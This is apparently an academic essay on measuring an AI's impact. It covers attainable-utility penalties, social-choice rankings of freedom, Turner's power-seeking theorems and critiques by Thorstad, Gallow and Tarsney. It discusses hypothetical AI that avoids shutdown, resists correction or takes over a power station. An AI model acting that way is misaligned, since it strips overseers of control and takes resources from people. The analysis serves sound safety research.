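We can apply the same calculation to a single action by taking the standard deviation of $\Delta_r$ over the household's four goals. For the vase, one change is 0.75 below the average and three are 0.25 above it, which gives $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.43$.

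| What the robot does | Change in attainable value (vase, chair, bread, portrait) | Average absolute change | Spread of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Locks the storeroom | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scatters the gravel | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hubinger's measure reverses the earlier order and ranks breaking the vase above locking the storeroom. Locking the storeroom hurts every project equally, so it has no more impact by this measure than scattering the gravel. Breaking the vase puts one goal at a disadvantage against the other three, which is close to what Turner means by value impact.

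Turner objected that avoiding shutdown is good for almost every goal, so the spread should be small for almost any set of goals, yet avoiding shutdown is a standard example of an action with large objective impact. Hubinger replied that he himself had mixed up two ideas. His formula is about whether one AI can serve all of our possible goals equally well, but when he wrote about objective impact, he was thinking about how resources are divided among all the agents in the world. An AI that escapes shutdown and takes over a power station shifts resources from everyone else to itself. The formula doesn't measure that shift, because the power station would be equally useful to the AI under most goals. The formula may still be a good test of whether a method of pursuing goals serves them all equally well.

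The spread is also sensitive to goals that nobody can affect. One commenter gave the example of maximising the number of perpetual motion machines. If we add this goal to the household's list, its attainable value is 0 whatever the robot does, so locking the storeroom now lowers the attainable value of four goals by 0.5 and leaves the fifth unchanged. The spread rises from 0 to 0.2, although the lock does what it did before. The commenter thought that rescaling the goals somehow might fix this but didn't know how.

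Hubinger described his measure and Turner's as two summaries of one distribution, and they seem more useful together. An event has objective impact in Turner's sense if the average change is large and the spread is comparatively small, as with the storeroom. If the spread is larger than the average, as with the vase, the event matters mainly to people with particular goals. If a penalty combines everything into one average, a designer can't use it to tell which kind of damage the robot has done.

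### Two descriptions of one world

One of Turner's theorems complicates his claim that world state is the wrong abstraction for impact. The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states, where each action has one certain result. He proved that a map of which states lead directly to which others determines the world's attainable utility landscape, and that the landscape also determines the map. The landscape is his term for the collection of attainable utilities for every possible goal from every state. The proofs are in the appendices of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

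Anyone who has the map knows what leads to what, and can work out the best plan for any goal and so the landscape. More surprisingly, the map can also be recovered from the landscape, as a house with several rooms illustrates. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the hall. If the goal's value in the hall is 10, the agent must be able to stay there, since $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If the value is only about 5.26, the agent has to leave but can return every second step. In any other room, the goal's value is its value in the hall multiplied by 0.9 for each step of the shortest route. So if the value in the kitchen is 0.9 times the value in the hall, the kitchen leads straight to the hall. The values of one such goal for each room are enough to reconstruct the whole map, except for the names of the rooms and any duplicate actions.

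The attainable utility landscape can be a longer description than a list of what each action does in each state, though. With 100 states and 5 actions, that list has 500 entries, while the landscape for 100 goals has 10,000.

The theorem means that Turner can't fault a description of the state for lacking information about ability, at least if it includes the rules that connect one state to the next. His criticism still applies to measures that compare two snapshots, such as the count of changed objects, which barely registered the locked storeroom. Relative reachability is defined entirely by states, but it registers the lock because it uses the rules.

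Turner describes the landscape and the world's structure as containing the same information with different emphasis. He prefers the landscape because it emphasizes the ability to do things over the details of the world. But two descriptions that carry the same information can still give different measures of how much has changed, as "green" and "grue" do. The claim that state is the wrong abstraction is therefore best read as a claim that we should measure change by how far attainable utilities move instead of how far objects do. This preference is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it over the alternative, and real houses are neither finite nor certain in the way the theorem requires.

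The full landscape is value-neutral in the strong sense that it leaves out no goal. But a designer must reduce it to one number before using it as a penalty, and this is difficult. Turner also proved that in any world where an agent has a real choice and discounts the future, some choice improves its prospects for one goal and worsens them for another. If the robot moves the lamp to the easel, the prospects for the portrait improve and those for the chair worsen. The landscape records both changes exactly, but it contains no weights for deciding whether the household can now do more than before.

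## Ranking abilities without values: results from social choice and the philosophy of freedom

Some comparisons of ability need no weights. If the robot mends the family's broken oven and changes nothing else, the family can do everything it could before and also bake bread, so it can do more regardless of what it wants. Economists in social choice theory, which studies how to compare and combine preferences, have spent decades trying to extend such comparisons to harder cases. They rank sets of options by how much freedom each gives the person choosing. Philosophers have argued over whether anyone can measure freedom without judging which options are worth having.

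### When one set contains another

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) reviews the economists' results. Suppose we don't know what a person will want, but have a list of the preferences they might have. One set of options dominates another if, for every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best.

If the person might rank the options in any order, one set dominates another only if it contains every option in the other. Otherwise the other set has an option that the first lacks, and the person might like that option best. Dominance also assumes that the person makes the choice. In one of Foster's examples, a mortal enemy picks from the set instead, so an extra option can only harm the person.

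In the household, let an option be a project paired with the day the family does it. If the robot waits, the family can do any project today or later. Breaking the vase removes one project on every day, while locking the storeroom removes all four for a week. Both actions shrink the set of options, so both are losses whatever the family wants. But the family can still bake today if the vase is broken, and can still show the vase once the week is over if the storeroom is locked. Each action leaves an option that the other removes, so neither remaining set contains the other, and dominance doesn't rank the two actions.

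Such gaps become more common as the number of options grows. Four options form 15 non-empty sets, which make 105 pairs. One set contains the other in 50 of those pairs, so containment ranks about 48% of them. With 10 options, it ranks about 11% of the pairs, and with 20 options, about 0.6%.

Knowing something about people's preferences fills some of the gaps in the ranking. Foster adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which everybody prefers any of three options, "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", to any of three others, "bad", "awful" and "dismal". People may disagree about everything else. Any set with at least one good option then beats any set with none, and if two sets both have good options, the bad ones don't affect the comparison. A designer who was sure that every family prefers any project to any arrangement of stones could ignore the gravel in the same way. But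 this wouldn't settle the comparison between the vase and the lock as long as one family might care most about the vase and another about today's bread.

### Counting options

A designer who needs a verdict on every pair could simply count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three axioms has to do this:

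- Any two sets with only one option each give the same freedom, because neither allows a choice.
- Two options give strictly more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

To see why, we can start with the sets {vase} and {bread}, which tie because each has one option. Adding the chair to both preserves the tie, so {vase, chair} ties with {bread, chair}. By the same reasoning, {bread, chair} ties with {bread, portrait}, and so on until every pair of projects ties with every other pair. Repeating the step shows that all sets of three tie as well. Larger sets beat smaller ones, because {bread, chair} beats {bread}, and adding the vase to both means that {vase, bread, chair} beats {vase, bread}. The ranking therefore depends only on the number of options.

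The number depends on what counts as an option. If an option is a project, the family has four options when the robot waits, three after it breaks the vase and four after it locks the storeroom. If an option is a project done either today or next week, the numbers are eight, six and four. Breaking the vase therefore removes more options than locking the storeroom if we count only projects, but fewer if we also count dates. The theorem holds for both descriptions and gives no reason to prefer either.

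In a deterministic environment, empowerment also ranks sets by counting their elements, so Pattanaik and Xu's theorem supports it too. Objections to the theorem's axioms therefore weaken the case for both measures.

Pattanaik and Xu called the counting rule naive and gave a counterexample. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one, but the rule ranks them equally because each set has two options. The problem comes from the axiom about adding an option. A train alone ranks equally with a red car alone, so the two sets must still rank equally after a blue car is added to each, even though the blue car nearly duplicates the red one.

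Sen objected that, by the axiom about single options, a person who can only have something dismal is as free as a person who can only have something wonderful, and the three bad options in his example give as much freedom as the three good ones. In 1991 he proposed a ranking that uses both quality and number. One set gives at least as much freedom as a second if we can pair each option in the second with its own option in the first that is at least as good. For five options ranked without ties, Foster finds that this ranking leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided. But "at least as good" refers to somebody's preferences, so the ranking isn't value-neutral.

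Foster also weakens the axioms to see how much each contributes. If we require only that an extra option never reduces freedom, the axioms allow just one more ranking, the trivial one in which all sets tie. If we also keep only the part of the third axiom about adding options, they allow only rankings that count options up to some ceiling, so ten options might be no better than five. He concludes that the axiom about single options is the crucial one, since it prevents us from using any information about options except that they are different. He thinks it is hard to do better than counting if we know nothing else about the options, but people usually do know more.

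### Flexibility and future tastes

Economists also explain why an option can be valuable even if nobody ends up choosing it. Foster's example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dance scenes and no fights, and on others she wants the reverse. One film is worth 5 to her on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, and another is worth −3 on a dance night and 3 on a fight night. If the two moods are equally likely, each film alone is worth 0 on average. If she can choose between them once she knows her mood, she gets 5 or 3, an average of 4.

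A third film, worth 0 in either mood, would add no value because Kamala would never pick it, but a count of her options would still rise from two to three. If she had to buy her ticket before she knew her mood, having both films to choose from would be worth no more on average than having one.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked in the opposite direction, from a person's ranking of sets to their possible moods. Suppose somebody can rank all the sets consistently and never thinks a set worse than part of itself. Suppose also that if adding certain options to a set makes it no better, adding them to a larger set that contains it makes no difference either. Kreps proved that this person ranks sets as if by the formula

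$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{a \in A} U(a, s)$$

where $A$ is the set of options, each $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, and $U(a,s)$ is the value of option $a$ under that taste, already weighted by its importance. The person needn't actually feel uncertain. But someone who strictly prefers having both films to having either one alone can't be acting on a single known taste, because with a single taste the better film would be just as good as both.

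This is almost the formula for power, with tastes in place of goals. The economist Kenneth Arrow's version, which Foster describes, is closer still because it gives each possible preference a probability and averages the value of the best option. Kreps's theorem is therefore a good reason to think that a measure of ability should have this form. It doesn't help us choose the goals, because Kreps infers a person's possible tastes from a ranking they already have, while Turner needs a goal distribution to produce a ranking.

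Even a complete ranking may not reveal the weights. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that representations like Kreps's can't separate tastes from beliefs about tastes. A 10% chance of wanting the vase with strength 10 contributes the same amount as a 50% chance of wanting it with strength 2. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, showed that a richer collection of choices determines the set of possible tastes almost uniquely. Ahn and Sarver (2013) showed that an observer who also sees what the person later picks from the sets can work out the probabilities too. These methods all require watching a particular person choose, which is a way of finding out what that person values.

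Counting options is a special case of Kreps's formula. If the person has one possible taste for each option, under which that option is worth 1 and everything else 0, then each option in the set adds 1 to the total, which is the number of options. So counting is equivalent to averaging over a list of goals, one for each option and all equally weighted, and it looks free of values because the list is implicit.

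Another list of preferences gives the same ranking but different amounts. Suppose that all 24 ways of ordering the four projects are equally likely and that a project's value is one plus the number of projects it beats. The best project in a set of one, two, three or four then has an average value of 2.5, 3.33, 3.75 or 4. Losing one project out of four lowers this average by about 6%, compared with 25% when each option has its own goal. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem fixes only the ranking, but calculating a penalty requires the amounts.

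Foster adds that one set has at least as high an average as another under every possible assignment of probabilities exactly when it dominates the other. When neither set dominates, the ranking depends on the weights, as it does for the vase and the lock. Breaking the vase lowers the average by the share of the total weight given to showing the vase, while locking the storeroom always lowers it by 0.5, so breaking the vase is worse if that share is more than half.

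### One goal or several

Giving every goal equal weight might seem to avoid choosing a share for the vase. But somebody still has to decide how many goals there are. The family could show the vase on the table, on the shelf or on the windowsill, and a careful designer might list each of these as a separate goal. If "show the vase" becomes $k$ goals and the chair, the bread and the portrait stay as they are, there are $k+3$ goals. Breaking the vase takes $k$ of them from 1 to 0, so its average impact is

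$$\frac{k}{k+3}$$

The lock halves every goal on the list, however long the list is, so its impact stays at 0.5.

| Goals that involve showing the vase | Impact of breaking the vase | Impact of locking the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.5 |

With three such goals the two actions tie, and with four, breaking the vase has the larger impact, even though nothing in the house has changed and the family may not care where the vase stands. The designer could also reduce the impact of breaking the vase to 1/11, or about 0.09, by keeping the vase as a single goal and splitting "bake bread" into eight goals, one for each shape of loaf.

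This is the problem of the red and blue cars again. One remedy is to merge duplicate goals or let them share one weight. A program could do this without any information about values if the goals had the same attainable value after every possible action. But the goals about the table and the shelf are only similar, because they stop matching once the robot breaks the shelf. The designer therefore needs a scale of similarity to decide how much weight they should share.

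Dominance doesn't depend on how many times a goal is listed, because repeating a goal doesn't change whether one action serves every goal at least as well as another. The vase and the lock are both still worse than waiting, and neither dominates the other.

### Traffic lights and religion

People often compare countries by how free they are. The European Liberal Forum's *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) quotes Berlin's view that the average Swede in 1958 was, on the whole, a good deal freer than the average citizen of Spain or Albania. Comparing countries this way seems to require some way of adding up freedoms.

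The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979) that how free people are depends on how significant their obstructed purposes are, so it can't be measured by counting the acts they are prevented from doing. He compared Britain with Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights per person. Londoners had to stop at red lights every day, whereas only some of them worshipped in public, and many of those did so once a week. A count of prevented acts might therefore rank Albania as the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because a ban on worship interferes with something central to people's lives, while a red light merely delays them.

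Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) defends a value-neutral measure. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, explains the distinction Carter relies on: a liberty has specific value as the liberty to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion, and non-specific value simply as a liberty. Someone who accepts this distinction can agree with Taylor that freedom of worship matters far more than being able to drive across town without stopping, and still treat the amount of freedom in each country as a separate question.

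The case for non-specific value rests largely on the limits of anyone's judgement. A government that protects only the liberties it considers valuable may be wrong about which ones are. People also discover better ways of living by trying things that others think worthless, and acting on one's own judgement may itself be part of a good life. The philosopher Matthew Kramer accepted that such mistakes matter but replied that judgements about which freedoms are significant are very often correct. On that view, neutrality is one consideration to weigh against others.

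Carter proposed measuring freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make. This avoids asking what the changes are worth, and he thought it would also deal with near-duplicate options. A choice of 21 brands of washing powder needn't give three times the freedom of a choice of seven. Once one brand lets you wash your clothes, another identical powder adds little more than the ability to take a different packet off the shelf.

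Kramer found that this conflicted with Carter's own formula, which counts combinations of actions that a person can perform together. Washing clothes appears in one combination with buying Persil and in another with buying Daz, so the formula counts it twice. Carter accepted that the formula was probably at fault. Garnett adds a problem that a better formula wouldn't fix. One restaurant offers fifty varieties of wine and another offers fifty merlots. Drinking any of these wines has much the same physical consequences, but the first list plainly offers more variety.

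Garnett thinks variety is much of what makes extra liberties valuable. If you might be wrong that a blue car is the best way to travel, being able to take a train protects you better against that mistake than being able to take a red car. But the variety of a set depends on how we classify its options. We think a choice between being a poet and being a pitcher is wider than a choice between two positions on a baseball team, but somebody who grouped jobs by their first letter would put the poet and the pitcher together. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* makes the same point in criticizing Carter, arguing that freedoms are diverse only if they differ significantly, and that significance is a matter of values.

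These values can be much less controversial than the ones that divide people over religion. In another of Garnett's examples, two people agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion, though they disagree completely about which choice is more valuable. Garnett therefore recommends a measure that combines the specific value of the liberties, their variety and their number. He includes their number as a partial safeguard against bias in judgements of variety. The weights depend on how strong one thinks the reasons for neutrality are, so the measure still relies on value judgements but makes them explicit.

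The economist Robert Sugden doubted that even the number of options could be neutral, because somebody has to divide them up before counting them. He asked of Carter's physical measure, "But why privilege physics?" A biologist or an artist would see different amounts of change in the same events. Carter replied that a measure can be neutral between people's values even if the reasons for adopting it are not. He is right, and the same was true of baselines. But physical extent is still a poor guide to loss, as it was with the scattered gravel.

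The formal results mostly favour Taylor. Dominance doesn't rank Britain and Albania, just as it doesn't rank the vase and the lock, because people in each country could do something that people in the other could not. Ranking them requires either preferences or a way of dividing up acts, and there are many ways to divide them. This also weakens Taylor's own example. He counts every stop at a red light, but someone could just as well count every prayer, sermon and procession that the ban prevented, and Britain might then come out freer. So counting gives no reliable answer, including the absurd one he feared, until somebody has settled what to count.

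This doesn't refute Carter's claim that freedom has non-specific value, and Kreps's theorem suggests where some of that value comes from. People who are unsure what they will want have a reason to keep options they don't want now, but the reason is stronger for some options than for others. Garnett asks whether it is better to choose from a fridge with 500 identical cans of Coke than from one with 50. On Kreps's account, the extra 450 cans are worth nothing to someone who will never care which can they get, however many more physical changes the cans allow that person to make.

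## What the power theorems prove about most goals

The choice of weights would matter less if most goals favoured the same events. Turner's idea of objective impact depends on this, since the asteroid is objectively bad only if nearly every agent in its path would be worse off. He lacked formal support for this when he wrote *Value Impact*. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* later provided it by proving theorems about what is best for most of the goals an agent could have.

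### One ghost and two fruits

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can choose to end with a cherry or an apple. We ignore the game's usual score and let a goal be any way of assigning rewards to these three endings.

The three simplest goals each give a reward of 1 for one ending and 0 for the others. Only the goal of meeting the ghost favours going left, and the other two favour going right. If all three have equal weight, Pac-Man's average attainable value is 2/3 if he goes right and 1/3 if he goes left.

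Most goals give some reward to more than one ending. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to the ghost, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. We can permute it by reassigning the same three numbers among the endings. The six goals this produces are together called an orbit.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
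| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Two thirds of the goals again favour going right, as they would with any three different numbers. When the ghost has the highest number, the goal favours going left. Swapping that number with the cherry's gives one goal that favours going right, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. So there are two goals that favour going right for each one that favours going left.

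### Why the larger room wins

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with a finite number of states. In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and each choice is permanent. Each room has two spots that the agent can move between. It can also stay for as long as it likes at either spot in the right-hand room, but at only one spot in the left-hand room.

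Every plan for the left-hand room therefore has a matching plan for the right-hand room, which also offers one extra plan. Let $\phi$ be the permutation that swaps the rewards of matching spots. If going left is better under the reward function $R$, then

$$V_{\text{right}}(\phi R) \;\ge\; V_{\text{left}}(R) \;>\; V_{\text{right}}(R) \;\ge\; V_{\text{left}}(\phi R)$$

where each $V$ is the most the agent can get by going that way. The first step holds because the right-hand room can copy any plan from the left. The last step holds because, after the swap, plans for the left-hand room earn only what their matching plans on the right earned before. So going right is better under $\phi R$, and each goal that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right.

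Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the permutations, which the right-hand room can tie but never lose. Their definition of "most" is weaker than the everyday meaning because a tie satisfies it. Each vote also compares only two options. There may be a majority for right over left and another for left over shutdown, but the two majorities may consist of different goals, so it doesn't follow that most goals rank all three options in that order.

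Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because it is a single state that the agent can't leave. They also suggest that an optimal agent in a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it would strictly reduce the agent's options. This would give a robot a reason to spare the vase even if nobody cared about it. But the same reasoning would protect the gravel even more strongly, as relative reachability does.

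The result about which action is best also requires that the agent can't get into either room by a third action. If there is a back door, or if the agent can step aside and return before choosing, the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the required symmetries are hard to satisfy. Their results for average reward cover more environments, but they describe where the agent tends to end up and don't always show which action it takes first.

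An action's effect on power can also differ from its effect on most goals, because power is an average. Suppose an action lowers the value for each of three goals by 0.1 and raises it for a fourth by 0.5. The average rises by 0.05, although three of the four goals are worse off. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. So a proof that an event is better for most goals doesn't establish that it increases power, and Turner's definition of objective impact requires both conditions.

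### Dreamland

The votes also depend on how the designer describes the environment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, each standing for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

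Suppose Pac-Man can choose between three "game over" screens after the ghost catches him, and each screen counts as a separate ending. There are now five endings, and three of them come after he is caught, so 60% of single-ending goals favour being caught.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then a designer could make an AI harmless by giving it a Dreamland. Or they could answer that a sophisticated agent would realise that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. But if so, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want, and we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

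The second answer seems right to me only as far as it goes for sheep, where the states are trivial by stipulation.

In other cases, someone has to decide which states are alike. A designer could merge any states that no goal distinguishes, but would first need to know which goals to consider. The theory of option sets has the same problem with duplicate goals.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

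The first paper covers only agents that act optimally and can observe the full state of the world. Turner and colleagues concede that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

Turner and Tadepalli relax both assumptions. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is "retargetable" if rearranging the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every setting that leads to outcomes in $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that lead to outcomes in $B$, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Then in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to outcomes in $B$ as in $A$. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has five possible first moves. If an agent takes the move with the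 highest reward, at least four times as many rearrangements of the reward function lead it to make one of the other moves as lead it to go down.

The theorem is general enough to apply to settings that have nothing to do with goals. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man runs into the ghost only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings keep him alive. But if the controls were rewired so that the numbers 1 to 5 all sent him into the ghost, most settings would kill him in the same maze. The outcome under most settings therefore depends on the controls as well as the environment.

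Counting permutations also treats them all as equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad argues that we can learn little from the permutations about how any particular agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we describe someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations rank a crime highest, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one.

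Thorstad also objects that wanting to be in a good position to achieve one's goals is compatible with almost any goal, including saving the whales. To predict a catastrophe, we would need to know what the agent wants to do with its power.

Turner (2022) wrote in the abstract of his dissertation that the theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", since most agents' goals conflict with ours. But he had already told Filan in 2021 that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties we want in an advanced AI. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote to their paper that rewards change a network during training without necessarily making it pursue reward afterwards. Turner later said that the first paper had very much made the mistake of treating reward as a trained agent's goal. He still thought the theorems were informative about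 decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

These doubts mostly concern predictions about AI systems. The designer of the household's robot uses the goals only to measure what the family can still do, so the designer doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour. But the measure is useful only if those goals resemble the family's. Thorstad's argument about permutations applies here too, because a family that wants bread could not easily have wanted one particular arrangement of stones instead.

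### Weights and units

A designer must choose one goal distribution to calculate power, and the choice can reverse the result. Turner and colleagues note that even the shutdown state has the most power if the distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being in that state. In the household, let $w$ be the weight on showing the vase, with the other three goals sharing the rest.

| Weight on showing the vase ($w$) | Power lost by breaking the vase | Power lost by locking the storeroom |
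|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

As before, the order of the two actions reverses when $w$ passes 0.5.

We could try to avoid choosing $w$ by counting the permutations of its weights under which each action is worse, as Turner and colleagues do. Suppose the vase has a weight of 0.70 and the other goals have 0.10 each. Moving the 0.70 to the chair, the bread or the portrait gives three more weightings. Under each of these, the loss from breaking the vase is only 0.10, so locking the storeroom is worse under three of the four weightings. Whatever weights we start with, breaking the vase can be worse in at most a quarter of the permutations, because at most one goal can have more than half of the weight.

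This result doesn't depend on the weights, but it depends on a list of four goals. It also doesn't help a family that cares about its vase more than everything else, because their weighting is in the minority.

Units cause a similar problem. Multiplying a reward function by 2 doesn't change which plan is best, so nobody can discover the right units by watching what an agent chooses. But if the reward for showing the vase is 2 instead of 1, and the four goals keep equal weights, the average loss from breaking the vase doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If the reward is $k$, the average loss is $k/4$ from breaking the vase and $(k+3)/8$ from locking the storeroom. Breaking the vase is therefore worse whenever $k$ is greater than 3, even though the family's wishes haven't changed.

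The denominator in the AUP penalty cancels a change of units that affects every goal equally, but not one that affects only the vase goal. A designer could instead rescale each goal so that the most the family can attain is 1, as in the running example, but that means deciding that the goals count equally.

Counting the goals that favour each action avoids the problem of units. In the Pac-Man table, for example, doubling all the numbers in a row doesn't change the best direction. But the count doesn't include how much each goal gains or loses, and a penalty needs that information.

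### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that we expect her to like every possible world equally, that she is equally likely to like a world more or less than we expect, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. He proves that, in any one-off choice, she is as likely to prefer option $A$ to option $B$ as $B$ to $A$.

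This doesn't mean that every option is equally likely to be her favourite. The expected value of an uncertain option is an average over its possible outcomes, and very good and very bad outcomes partly cancel out. If Sia's liking for each world follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the expected value of option $A$ is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

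where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. This is $\sigma$ for a certain outcome, about $0.71\sigma$ for a coin toss and $0.5\sigma$ for four equally likely outcomes. Options with more certain outcomes are therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. So Sia is somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance.

Gallow finds that Sia is also biased towards keeping her current desires and towards choices that give her more choices later. The second bias agrees with the Pac-Man example. But he finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. For instance, if Sia is a disruptive agent, staying alive may leave more to chance than dying would.

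He also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. This distinction weakens predictions that AI systems will seek power. It is less of a problem for objective impact, which concerns how much better or worse off an event leaves an agent, whether or not the agent would have pursued that event.

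Gallow finds it plausible that some of these things would be valuable. But if "power" means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, he thinks the claim that power is valuable is uninteresting, since birthday candles are also valuable if you give up nothing to get them. If "power" means having more options, the claim may be false, because more options can be a burden. A longer menu, for example, takes longer to read.

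### Easy to please and hard to please

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He describes a situation by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery gives the probability of each outcome. He then considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goals and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, this agent is more likely to choose the situation with more lotteries. If that situation extends the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

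Tarsney accepts that these results are elementary but still finds them interesting. They imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain more power. They also support the claim that survival is useful for most goals, because a dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could usually get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

The results extend dominance to uncertain outcomes but leave the same gaps in the ranking of situations. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can fill these gaps for every distribution of goals he allows.

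His proof compares two kinds of control over a lottery. Suppose the lottery has four outcomes. With the first kind of control, the agent can veto one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while an agent that is hard to please values one at 1 and three at 0.

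| Agent | Expected value with a veto | Expected value with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto, which lets it rule out the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost, which lets it raise the chance of the one outcome it wants. If half of all agents are of each kind, the average is 2/3 in both situations. With any other mix, the averages differ. Treating every outcome alike therefore doesn't determine which situation gives more power. A designer also has to know how many outcomes agents tend to be satisfied with.

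Tarsney thinks this matters less at the extremes. An agent with near-absolute power could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, so such power would attract almost any agent unless its prospects were already excellent or it had to sacrifice a great deal. If future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much power, he thinks the results may predict their behaviour fairly well. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be enough to worry about. But the results would predict much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power may mean giving up a quiet private life.

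The theorems therefore best support the idea of objective impact for events like the asteroid, which take away nearly everything an agent could do. For smaller events, the results depend on the environment and the class of goals, so they can change if the designer describes the states differently or includes other goals.

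## Whose ability counts: theory and tests with several agents

The power theorems vary an agent's goals but keep the agent the same. Even if a measure gave the same result for every goal, a designer would still have to decide whose ability it should be based on.

### The flooded forest

Turner imagines the ocean submerging a forest, which lowers a deer's chances of survival there and raises a fish's. Both animals want to survive and both are at the scene, so the difference comes from their capabilities. Turner therefore holds that an event's impact depends on the agent's capabilities as well as its goals, vantage point and knowledge.

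All four apply to the household. The locked storeroom matters less to someone who can pick locks, who needs nothing from inside, who is away for the month, or who knows where to find a spare key. Averaging over many goals removes the dependence on goals but leaves the other three.

Turner accepts this. In his view, finding \$100 has objective impact only for the finder, because the money would help the finder with almost any goal and leaves most other people unaffected. If somebody dropped the money, that person has lost what the finder gained. Turner also describes objective impact to a location, meaning that events there tend to affect agents whose plans pass through it. This idea fits the closure of an airport, since travellers to many destinations need the airport for the same purpose. It fits the forest less well, because the flood helps some of the animals and kills others.

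### The AI's ability as a stand-in

A designer wants to protect people's ability to achieve their goals, but the preservation penalty (AUP) measures the AI's own ability. When Turner proposed the method in 2018, he considered measuring what people can attain but decided this would be complicated. The designer would need a model of what each person can do, what they know and how they would respond. The AI can estimate its own attainable utilities from its model of its own actions, so Turner used these to approximate people's attainable utilities.

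The approximation is reasonable when the robot and the family depend on the same things. If the robot breaks the vase, neither can display it, and if it burns the flour, neither can bake. When they compete for something, one gains ability as the other loses it. An AI that takes over a power station gains abilities that other people lose, but AUP still penalises the takeover because it penalises gains as well as losses.

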